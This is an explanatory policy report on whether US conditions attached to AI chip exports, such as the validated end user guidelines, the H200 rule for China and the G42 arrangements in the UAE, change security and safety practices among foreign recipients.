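# Can conditions on access to AI chips spread safety practices abroad?

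## How a condition on chip access could change conduct abroad

AI chips are processors that carry out the huge numbers of parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, and a company without its own can rent computing power from one that has them. The United States has considerable control over the supply of the best chips. It has used that control since 2018 to restrict what China can buy, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of the restrictions.

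A restriction can block a chip sale outright, or it can allow the sale if the buyer meets stated requirements, for instance on how to guard the chips or whom to let use them. Supply on such terms is conditional access, and the foreign company or government that accepts the terms is the recipient. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), openly offered access to large numbers of chips to companies and countries "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". BIS later stopped enforcing the licence requirements that this framework set for particular destinations, but newer rules still attach conditions to chip access.

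An offer of AI chips with safety conditions may lead the recipient to change its practices, or the recipient may agree to the conditions, buy the chips and carry on as before.

### Where the leverage comes from

Few firms design AI chips. The five that the research institute Epoch AI tracks (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to its *AI Chip Sales*. Even fewer firms manufacture the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, held a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the market research firm TrendForce cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026), which uses the same data, puts Samsung of South Korea at 5.9% and SMIC of China at 5.4%, and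 reports that processors for AI servers kept TSMC's 5/4- and 3-nanometre lines full.

Those shares cover chips of every kind, including the cheap ones in televisions. TSMC's lead was already much larger on the finer production lines in 2020, at about 90% of the contract market for those lines, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Sastry and colleagues also point out that a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. The United States therefore doesn't hold all of the leverage, and its government has had to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan to align their controls on chipmaking equipment.

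The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers US-made goods wherever they are and some goods made in foreign factories. A foreign-made AI chip falls under the US rules if it matches a description on the US control list and has one of two links to US technology. Either the chip is the "direct product" of certain controlled technology or software, or the factory (or a major component of it) is the direct product of such technology from the United States. So a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Taiwanese designer can fall under US rules because of the equipment in the factory.

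Whether a sale covered by the rules needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer. Sales of the most advanced chips to a company headquartered in China need one wherever the company operates, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). Since 19 November 2026 most sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand have needed one too, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). The rule that introduced this requirement also covers data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Its purpose is to stop buyers from getting round the limits on shipments by renting computing power instead, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super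 Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical. Anyone can copy a file, but officials can count chips and keep them from a buyer, and a large cluster of chips draws a conspicuous amount of power. They note that withholding computing power from an actor that violates norms is one way to enforce those norms. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips with uranium, which gave the states that secured it the power to enforce regulations and negotiate treaties. Their main concern is keeping chips from terrorists and small hostile states, so they want governments to know where the chips are. Conditional access is a more ambitious use of control over chips, since the supplier provides them and hopes to shape what happens next.

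A recipient with another source of chips, even a worse one, has less to lose by breaking a condition on access. Huawei, one of the five chip designers Epoch lists, is Chinese. The Congressional Research Service describes several ways around US export controls: Chinese firms buy through companies that are not on US lists and may stockpile before new rules take effect, while US designers sell China chips that fall just under the performance limits. Some people argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, though Chinese policy aimed at self-reliance anyway.

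Sales to foreign owners are also a smaller part of the market than the attention they get suggests. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29% includes the capacity of all other US firms. Many foreign users therefore rent US chips from a US company, and the rental contract may matter more to them than any export licence.

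### What a supplier can ask for

The University of South Florida's *Export Controls* defines an export control as a law, policy or regulation that governs the export of sensitive goods, and an export licence as the official approval for a particular export. A licence is a natural place to attach a condition because the agency can refuse it. Conditions on recipients come in three kinds, which differ considerably in how easy they are to check.

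A security condition requires the recipient to guard chips, data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) against theft, resale or unauthorised use. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, requires the exporter to describe the physical security at the final recipient's site. A visiting official can check whether the fence and guards exist and whether the number of chips matches the paperwork.

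A conduct commitment is a promise to keep the chips, or the company, out of certain kinds of work. Under the same rule, the exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no barred military user will get remote access to them. An inspector can learn very little about whether these commitments are kept by walking round the building, and would need to know who the customers are, who owns them and what they run.

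AI safety practice is work to find and limit the dangers of AI models themselves. A supplier could, for example, require the recipient to test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a biological weapon, and to report the results before release. Checking compliance would require access to the model and a judgement about the quality of the tests. None of the nine certifications in the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule concerns AI safety practice, and trading chips for AI safety commitments remains mostly a proposal. Several of the certifications protect US customers rather than govern the recipient's behaviour, for instance by capping exports to China and Macau at half of what the US market has received.

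Under that rule, the exporter makes the certifications. It collects a description of the recipient's customer screening, passes it to BIS and certifies the rest itself. The recipient's conduct is at issue, but the recipient may never deal with BIS, which set the terms. This makes the terms easier for BIS to administer, but the recipient is probably more likely to forget them.

### Payment, fear and habit

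In the simplest case, a recipient meets a condition because it values the chips more than it minds complying. The supplier has the most leverage before delivery, because afterwards the chips stay with the recipient and keep working for several years, even if the recipient breaks its promises.

A company that already has its chips may still keep to the conditions because it wants the next shipment. Epoch AI finds that computing power grows so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's stock even if no chip ever wore out. A company that loses its supply today still has its machines, but within two years it will have only a small fraction of its competitors' computing power.

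Security practices adopted to meet a condition could also outlast the deal, and even the supplier's interest in it. A company may hire a head of security, install access logs and train its staff to question unusual customers. Keeping these measures going costs less than starting them did. The new staff have reason to defend their jobs, and some will take their methods to other employers.

### When cheating pays

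The amount of inspection needed to make the threat of a cut-off work can partly be calculated. In a hypothetical example, continued chip supply is worth $200 million a year to a data centre company. Real compliance with the supplier's security condition, including guards, access controls and staff who check customers, costs $15 million a year. Paper compliance, meaning certificates and written policies that the company doesn't put into practice, costs $2 million, which saves the company $13 million a year.

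Suppose the supplier cuts off a cheat for one year, and call the yearly chance of detection *p*. The cheat's expected loss is *p* × $200 million. Cheating stops paying when that exceeds the $13 million saved:

*p* > 13 / 200 = 6.5%

If the company instead expects the supplier to restore access after three months, it stands to lose only $50 million, so the chance of detection must exceed 13 / 50, or 26%. The supplier would need to catch cheats four times as often to deter them equally well.

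Other assumptions change the threshold just as much. If the supplier acts on only half the violations it finds, the two figures double, to 13% and 52%. If the company could replace $150 million of the $200 million with chips from elsewhere, a year-long cut-off would cost it $50 million, and the threshold would again be 26%. With those alternative chips and a three-month cut-off, the company would lose $12.5 million, less than the $13 million saved, so even certain detection would not deter it.

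The calculation leaves out fines, lost customers and managers' fear of prosecution, which all discourage cheating, though US penalties reach US firms more easily than foreign ones. Cadence, a US maker of chip design software, paid about $213 million in 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university. The calculation also assumes that a company knows *p*, when in reality it guesses.

The evidence on the real values is discouraging for China, the hardest case. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users there, which suggests a low *p*. It also describes decisions that might lead recipients to expect a short punishment. In July 2025 BIS dropped a licence requirement on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms. A month later it approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip on terms that would give the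 US government 15% of the proceeds. Neither decision forgave a violation, but recipients can see that a government taking a share of sales loses money when it stops them.

### Selection and paper compliance

A recipient that passes inspection two years into a deal may have behaved well for reasons unrelated to the condition. A company that already spent the $15 million for its own reasons, perhaps because its banking customers insisted, gives up nothing by accepting the terms, so it will be among the keenest to sign. Through this selection effect, the deal admits recipients who already behaved well, and their good behaviour then looks like its result. Approval in advance is prone to this problem. One example is BIS's validated end user programme, which clears a foreign facility to receive chips without a licence for each order.

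Selecting companies that are already careful helps a supplier who mainly wants the chips in careful hands, but it does not spread careful habits to anyone new. Telling selection apart from a change in conduct requires measuring a company's practices before the deal, and preferably before the company learned of the requirement. A company may tighten its security months before signing in order to qualify, so a measurement taken at signing would miss a change that the condition caused. Companies that applied and failed, or that never applied, also give a useful comparison.

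Paper compliance produces the opposite error, in which the documents improve but the practice does not. The January 2026 rule leaves room for this because most of its terms rest on descriptions and certifications. The only independent check it requires is by a US testing laboratory, which confirms before export that the chips are no more powerful than the application says but does not examine the recipient. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year and put the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes each. That estimate leaves out the security work the forms describe, which takes much more effort than filling them in.

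The rule commits the Bureau of Industry and Security to routinely confirming the accuracy of "relevant elements" of the certifications, by any method it sees fit. How useful the certifications are depends on whether it does. A written policy at least gives an inspector something specific to test, and a false statement gives the supplier a reason to act.

### Five levels of change

"The condition worked" can mean anything from a signature to a new norm across an industry. Five levels cover most of the distance.

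| Level of change | Evidence it needs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | The signed terms, or a public statement precise enough that a breach would be recognisable | Wording so loose that no conduct could violate it |
| Documented | Policies, certificates and audit reports, along with who did the audit and who paid for it | Paper compliance |
| Practised | Unannounced visits, chip counts against shipping records, access logs, trial break-ins, and the same measurements from before the condition | Selection, and visits that the site expected |
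| Kept up once access is secure | Repeat measurements after delivery, after the supplier relaxes its checks, or after the deal ends | A recipient that still hopes for another shipment |
| Extended to sites or firms that the deal does not cover | Measurements at the recipient's other sites and at firms that never signed, beside similar firms elsewhere | A general trend, such as a new law or stricter customers |

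The evidence is harder to get for each successive row. Anyone with the text can judge a promise, but judging practice requires access to the site and, for AI safety, to the models as well. Whether a practice lasts becomes clear only after the supplier has lost its leverage, and the chip deals struck since 2024 have had little time to reach that point. Similar but older deals, in fields such as nuclear trade and aviation safety, have run long enough to provide some evidence.

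How a recipient's safety practices change over time also gives a clue to why it adopted them. If it complied only to get the chips, its practices should slip soon after they arrive. If it fears a cut-off, its practices should improve or slip depending on how often inspectors visit and how consistently the supplier has carried out its threats. Only if the practices have become habits should they stay much the same after the deal ends.

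The spread of safety practices beyond the deal is the hardest effect to establish, and a condition can also make conduct there worse. A recipient that has promised to keep a barred customer off its US chips might move that customer to a second data centre that no agreement covers. The first site would pass every inspection and its records would show a real improvement, but the customer would still have its computing power. An evaluator who looked only at sites under the condition would count this as a success, so the evidence has to cover sites the supplier has no right to inspect.

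## The conditions the United States wrote for chip exports, 2024–2026

The fullest terms that the United States has put in writing for foreign AI data centres were part of its validated end user (VEU) programme. BIS opened the programme to data centres in autumn 2024, and in January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added 19 paragraphs of guidelines for data centres seeking VEU status. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS repealed most of it in November 2026, apparently without having approved any data centres. The guidelines therefore show what US officials wanted from recipients, but no recipient seems to have had to follow them.

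### What the programme offered

BIS created the Validated End User (VEU) programme in 2007, and foreign-owned chip factories in China used it to import US tools. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended it to data centres in certain countries where, at the time, exporters otherwise needed individual licences to ship advanced chips. According to BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), an operator would meet strict security requirements up front and accept on-site reviews and new reporting duties, and BIS might ask the operator's government for assurances. In return, the operator would get predictable deliveries without individual licences and could move equipment between its own approved sites.

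The predictability probably mattered more to operators than the saved paperwork. They commit money to land, power and cooling long before the chips arrive, and a licence refused midway through the project could leave them with a building and no chips to put in it.

A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State decides who gets VEU status. Under BIS's *End-User Review Committee Procedures*, the committee must vote unanimously to admit an applicant, so any one department can keep a company out. Removing a company takes only a majority vote.

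The Diffusion Rule then made VEU status depend on a company's home country. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), a newsletter article for investors, describes three groups of countries: a few close allies with unrestricted access to chips, China and other embargoed countries with none, and more than 120 countries in between that faced national limits on computing power. A company from an allied country could seek "universal" status, which covered sites in many countries. A company from the middle group could seek "national" status, but only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. If either government cancelled the arrangement, the company could lose its status regardless of its own conduct.

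A company with universal status could have put at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied countries, and at most 7% in any single country there. A US company would also have had to keep at least half in the United States. These limits applied regardless of how well a site guarded its chips. They served another aim of the rule, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

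### What an approved data centre would have had to do

BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* (Supplement No. 10 to part 748 of the export regulations) first required the applicant, its parent and its subsidiaries to have no ties, including joint research projects, to barred military and intelligence users. The applicant also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from firms based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It had to report joint ventures with firms from those countries and follow US rules on outbound investment as if it were American.

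The company also had to disclose any ownership stake held from an embargoed country, except stakes below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, in companies that trade mainly on an allied stock exchange. BIS would judge foreign influence over the company by the standards that the US government applies to contractors who handle classified work. For a cloud company in the Gulf or Southeast Asia with Huawei equipment in its data centers, these terms could have meant replacing suppliers and turning away investors, a much bigger change than hiring guards.

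On 1 February and 1 August each year, the company would send BIS a count of its advanced chips at each facility. It had to explain any losses, including chips that had broken down, moved or gone to another buyer. For example, if shipping records showed 20,000 chips delivered and the company reported 19,200 in place and 800 failures, an inspector could ask for the failed chips or the disposal records, since the guidelines required a verifiable disposal procedure. The company also had to keep its records for five years and cooperate when BIS audited records or buildings.

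The security terms came largely from US government practice. A data centre had to meet the security controls in NIST 800-53, a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It had to meet them at a level consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest grade in the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services. It also had to meet nine controls that the guidelines list by number, one of which requires trial break-ins at the building. The server areas could not have windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours unless the site had a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

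An outside assessor had to attest each year that the site met the NIST controls. The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP and to have already certified a FedRAMP High cloud provider. This was the strongest check in the guidelines, because an assessor who signed carelessly would risk losing its accreditation. US defence contractors, who attest to a related NIST standard, provide some evidence of how reliable such attestations are.

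Other terms protected AI models. The weights of the most advanced closed models had to be stored on devices that no other organisation used, and the company had to limit how fast data could leave through each interface to them. An interface fast enough to leak the weights within six months could offer only narrow, reviewed functions, such as answering requests. For a model with one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second (10¹² bytes divided by 15.8 million seconds). About 320 people chatting with the model at once would reach it if each received 200 bytes of text a second, so any popular chatbot would have come under the stricter terms.

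The guidelines also barred an approved company, without permission from BIS, from training one of the most advanced models outside the allied countries or renting out computing power for that purpose to a company from elsewhere. They did not restrict running finished models. Model weights could be sent outside the allied countries only to a secured facility that an allied company owned or operated, and never to an embargoed country.

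The company needed a plan for vetting everyone with access to the site or its systems. Former employees of an embargoed country's government, armed forces or intelligence services could not have unescorted access. Former employees of ordinary companies based in such a country needed extra checks.

A separate paragraph on human rights made the company responsible for preventing the use of US-controlled items for censorship, "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance" or abusive collection of genetic data. It also required the company to have either a credible plan for respecting human rights or a record of doing so. But the yearly attestation covered only the NIST controls, so BIS would have had to learn of an abuse from the company, an audit or the press. The guidelines do not specify which country's law determines whether surveillance is unlawful, and a recipient's government could easily regard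 its own surveillance as legal.

A company that broke the terms could lose its status in one country or worldwide, and with it future chip allocations and licences. Losing it worldwide would be a severe penalty, but the United States would find it hard to impose on a large company over a lapse at one site, and recipients would probably know that.

| Kind of condition | What the guidelines required | Who would check |
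|---|---|---|
| Security condition | Limits on transferring chips, chip counts, ownership checks, site and network security, protection of weights, secure transport and disposal, staff vetting | An accredited assessor each year for the NIST controls; BIS audits for the rest |
| Conduct commitment | No military ties, no reliance on embargoed suppliers, limits on where and for whom to train advanced models, no support for repression | The company's own monitoring and disclosures, and BIS audits |
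| AI safety practice | Nothing | Nobody |
| Neither security nor conduct | Fixed shares of computing power for each region | BIS, from the chip counts |

The remaining paragraphs set out procedure, such as who may apply and when BIS may revoke the status. The paragraphs on training and cybersecurity come closest to AI safety practice, because they single out the most advanced models and require logs of how people use them. But a company could have met every term without testing whether its model would help someone build a weapon.

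The guidelines exempted the intentional publication of model weights, data or code from all of their terms. An approved company could have kept a dangerous model behind guards and rate limits for a year, then posted the weights online for anyone to download, without breaching the guidelines. The exemption probably reflects US export law, which mostly does not restrict published information. Security does support safety in one way, because a thief who takes a model's weights can strip out the developer's safeguards. But the guidelines dealt with who could get hold of a model and left the developer to manage its dangers.

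### How the bargain ended

The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. BIS gave them until January 2026 to meet the most demanding security terms, which covered site security, AI cybersecurity and staff. On 13 May, two days before the first deadline and eight months before the second, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

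Jenner & Block quotes BIS's complaint that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and would "stymie American innovation". Morrison Foerster adds that industry, partner governments and allies had protested against it. Gayed, who supports deregulation, argues that it drove allied governments to negotiate with chip suppliers outside the United States, though he gives no examples. He objects mainly to the national limits and the control on model weights. He does not complain about guards or audits, so the rule's unpopularity is weak evidence of whether data centres would have accepted the security conditions without those other restrictions.

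The rule then remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Supplement No. 10 was still there in August 2026, and Pillsbury describes companies having to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. Companies had little reason to pay for a FedRAMP-grade data centre to gain a status that the government had promised to abolish.

Non-enforcement also weakened controls largely unrelated to the VEU programme. It opened a loophole for selling advanced chips to Chinese companies' sites outside China, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. BIS moved to close the loophole about a year later, when nobody could say how many chips had been sold through it. Its guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips they had already received, or suppliers to stop servicing them.

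BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in its November 2026 rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, where it states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The repeal abolished several licence exceptions and the export classification for model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. The new rule's licence requirements restrict particular sales but offer no general path to approval.

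No data centre appears to have gained VEU status before the repeal. An approval would be hard to hide, because BIS would name the site in Supplement No. 7, the public list of places where exporters may ship. Under the rules in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice to exporters, a company with national status could give a corporate address instead of the data centre's location, but its name would still appear. In February 2025 the published list had a column for the type of status, and the Chinese subsidiary of the chip designer AMD, for example, was listed as "General". In practice, the closest thing to these conditions was in individual licences, such as the terms for G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

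This older, general branch is probably all that remains of the VEU programme. Gayed reports in an investor newsletter that the November 2026 rule removed the data centre framework from the section of the regulations that governs VEU status. A newsletter is weak evidence on a point of law, but BIS did amend the part of the regulations that contains this section, along with nine others.

The general branch has shrunk too. In September 2025 BIS removed from it Intel's factory in Dalian and the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK hynix, two South Korean memory chip makers (BIS, 2025). The US government then gave Samsung and SK hynix annual licences for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Reuters. Washington evidently still trusted both companies with US equipment, so the change looks more like a shift in policy than a punishment. If data centres offered a similar status in future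 could lose it without breaking a rule, they would have less reason to spend money on keeping the rules.

### Conditions that grow with the order

BIS did not publish its first attempt to replace the Diffusion Rule. It sent the rule, called "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows US regulation. In an earlier description of the project, the government had promised a "more streamlined framework" for the secure use of US AI technology abroad. The blog's author did not know why BIS had withdrawn the rule and expected a revised version.

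Press reports in 2026 described a tiered licensing plan with conditions that would depend on the size of the order. Medium orders would require inspections, and the largest would require the buyer to invest in the United States. The main changes in BIS's November rule did not include such tiers.

Matching inspections to order size makes sense when inspectors are scarce, because a large cluster is worth more to a smuggler or a foreign army than a few racks. It also gives buyers a reason to split one large order among several companies, so officials would need to know who owns each one.

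A requirement to invest in the United States is in effect part of the price of the chips. It is not a security condition or a conduct commitment, and it has nothing to do with AI safety practice. It could make fines against a foreign company more credible, because the company's factories or data centres in the United States would be within reach of a court. But the US government would also have more to lose by punishing a major investor. And wealth would decide who qualified for the largest shipments, regardless of how well buyers guarded their chips.

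### Faster chips for China, with lighter conditions

Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. To be eligible, a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and must have a total processing performance (TPP, the measure of computing power in US export rules) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

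The conditions on the recipient are far lighter than those in Supplement No. 10. BIS says in its summary that the recipient must have "demonstrated sufficient security procedures", but the binding text requires only that the exporter describe site security and customer screening. It does not mention FedRAMP, a yearly assessor or regular chip counts, all of which a data centre in an Indian city would have needed for VEU status. A data centre in Shanghai can receive H200s based on an exporter's account of its procedures. The comparison is not quite fair, since VEU status would also have covered faster chips, but the concern about military use is greater in China.

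Some of the conditions do affect how the recipient runs its business. The exporter must list the intended remote users of the chips who are in, or whose parent companies are based in, any of eight places, including China. For a Chinese cloud company, the list could include nearly all its customers for these chips. A recipient that rents out the chips also must not pass model weights trained on them to any user not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a customer from publishing its model's weights, as several Chinese developers routinely do. The rule has no publication exemption like the one in Supplement No. 10. BIS could easily spot a breach if a developer posted weights online, but would find it very hard to prove that one company had quietly sent a file to another.

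The laboratory test before export is the best-verified condition, though it only has to cover a sample of each shipment. The laboratory must have no stake in the deal. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time, and exporters who use it must then find another to get the more favourable review. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States first to qualify. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China would still face a presumption of refusal. So would H200s for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, even if BIS were willing to license them for the company's site in Shanghai.

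The volume limit holds a chip model's total sales to China and Macau to 50% of its total US sales, both counted from the chip's launch. If US customers have received two million units, exporters can send up to one million to China and Macau. The ceiling rises with US sales, so a chip made only for the Chinese market would have a ceiling of zero. A Chinese company cannot earn a larger allowance by guarding its chips better. Exporters must also show that sales to China will not delay US orders or use up factory capacity that US customers need.

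China's early response to the offer was mixed. In January 2026 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that customs authorities had told agents not to let H200s into the country, and that officials had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Later that month it reported that Beijing had cleared a first batch for import. These reports cover only the first weeks of the policy and may reflect an opening position in a negotiation as much as a settled decision.

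Even so, they point to a weakness in conditional access beyond the cost of compliance, which is that the buyer's government can block the purchase. A Chinese internet company might gladly describe its security measures and list its customers in return for H200s, but its government has other interests, such as a market for Huawei and less dependence on a supplier that can change its terms. If the government blocks the purchase, the company never gets the chips, and the US conditions have no effect on its conduct. Beijing may also object to the conditions themselves, since a US agency would be collecting the names of Chinese cloud customers.

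A supplier can lower its demands until the recipient's government agrees, or keep them high and accept that some recipients will buy elsewhere. The H200 rule leans towards low demands, so it can do little to change how a Chinese data centre operates. The Diffusion Rule made much heavier demands on countries with fewer chips of their own, but the United States itself abandoned it.

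## G42 and the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States have been bargaining over AI chips since 2023. Most of the US demands have fallen on G42, an AI and cloud computing group in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. When the talks began, G42 had Chinese suppliers and investments and wanted Nvidia chips, so the United States could ask it to cut those ties in exchange for access to the chips. By July 2026 G42 could buy the chips without a licence. It had changed its conduct by then, in ways that outsiders could partly see, but it is much less clear that it gained this permission because of the change.

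### Breaking with Chinese suppliers

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies were worried about G42's work with Chinese companies, including Huawei. Intelligence reports warned that these relationships could give the Chinese government the genetic data of millions of Americans, according to The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*. The CIA had also written a classified profile of G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. Xiao responded that he hadn't finished reading the Times story (Gordon 2023, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*). In January 2024 the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the Commerce Department to consider trade curbs on G42. The company "categorically" denied the committee's claims about links to China's government and military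 industry, according to SpaceWar.

G42 therefore stood to lose existing business as well as gain chips, since trade curbs could have cut it off from Microsoft and OpenAI. It gave way before the committee's letter arrived. In December 2023 Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers and buy American, explaining, "We cannot work with both sides", as Fortune (2023) reported. Two months later he said G42 had already sold all its investments in China, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024).

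There is fairly good evidence that G42 kept its hardware promise. According to Fortune (2024), a White House adviser said that Microsoft's deal with G42 had pushed Huawei out. In October 2025, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) described G42's data centres in the UAE as built from the ground up with only Western hardware. Neither account is a published inspection, and new buildings without Chinese equipment don't show what happened to the equipment in the old ones. But Huawei had supplied G42 before, so G42 seems to have changed its practices, rather than already being careful when the United States picked it.

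In July 2024, Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) reported that Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi firm, had taken over the management of G42's China fund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. Lunate belongs to a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon heads, and G42's parent company owns most of that conglomerate, according to EnterpriseAM. Xiao's statement may have been accurate about G42 itself, but the holdings ended up with the same sheikh, in a company that G42's promises didn't cover.

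It is hard to tell whether the transfer broke a commitment, because G42's 2023 deal with the Biden administration was secret. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the transfer raised questions about the spirit of that deal, and Pentagon officials reportedly doubted that G42 meant to leave China entirely. No public penalty followed.

In its reply to the House committee, G42 said it had followed a strategy since 2022 of aligning with US partners and not engaging with Chinese companies, according to EnterpriseAM. If so, American pressure in late 2023 changed little. But G42 was still announcing its break with Chinese suppliers in December 2023, so the 2022 date probably marks an intention to make that change.

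### The Microsoft agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The two companies signed what they call an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which in spite of its name is a contract between G42 and Microsoft. They drew it up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, and Microsoft (2024) describes it as backed by assurances to both. In a later account of its spending in the UAE, Microsoft calls it a binding framework "between two private companies". It commits both to meet or exceed US standards in four areas:

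- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- checks on who their customers are

Microsoft says it built a compliance operation based on industry auditing standards to carry this out, and revised the draft after hearing from members of Congress in both parties. The company doesn't say who audits the operation or what an audit has found.

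A private contract gives a government no direct way to punish a breach, so the US government's power over the arrangement came from export licences. That makes Microsoft the closest thing to a daily supervisor. Microsoft has a strong reason to make sure G42 complies, since it could lose its own licences over a scandal, but it has an equally strong reason to keep a small lapse quiet because it has committed $15.2 billion to the UAE for 2023 to 2029.

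By Microsoft's own account, licence conditions did change what it built. It says it was one of the few companies to get licences for the UAE under the Biden administration, in large part because of the "substantial work" it did to meet their security terms. Under those licences it brought in chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 processors. Further licences in September 2025, on updated terms, allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more. But Microsoft is an American company with plenty of security staff, so its compliance is weak evidence of how a foreign recipient would behave. G42 won some licences of its own in the same period, according to Semafor.

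### The campus and the chips

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a much larger deal. G42 would work with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank to build an AI campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* refers to joint commitments to protect the technology. The UAE also agreed to invest in digital infrastructure in the United States.

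The original plan allowed the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. American firms would manage 400,000 of them and G42 would get 100,000. In October 2025, after the UAE had agreed to reciprocal investments, the United States first approved exports for American companies such as Oracle, but not for G42. G42 protested that its safeguards already exceeded the licence terms. Semafor observed that G42 had few security upgrades left to offer because its existing protocols met industry standards.

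About six weeks later, on 19 November, the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42, about a third of its annual share under the original plan. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and that BIS was "engaging" with the company about them and would monitor compliance. The wording suggests that officials were still settling details when they announced the approval. The requirements aren't public, so outsiders can't compare them with what G42 does.

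G42 may have accepted tougher reporting terms in the six weeks between the refusal and the approval, but both decisions applied to more or less the same buildings, guards and procedures.

### How the separate environment works

G42 keeps its controlled chips in what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, which is meant to isolate them from the rest of the company's operations. G42 says the environment uses physical and digital access controls, staff screening, continuous logging and segregation of the controlled systems.

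Semafor reports that the servers use encryption that meets a US federal standard, and that G42 physically separates them from systems such as security cameras and cooling. Attackers often enter a network through neglected equipment of that kind, and the separation should keep them from reaching the servers that way. G42 screens customers, staff and visitors, and doesn't let Chinese nationals work at the sites. Sensors and software record what happens inside in real time. A sudden change in computing load might reveal, for example, that a customer is training a very large model.

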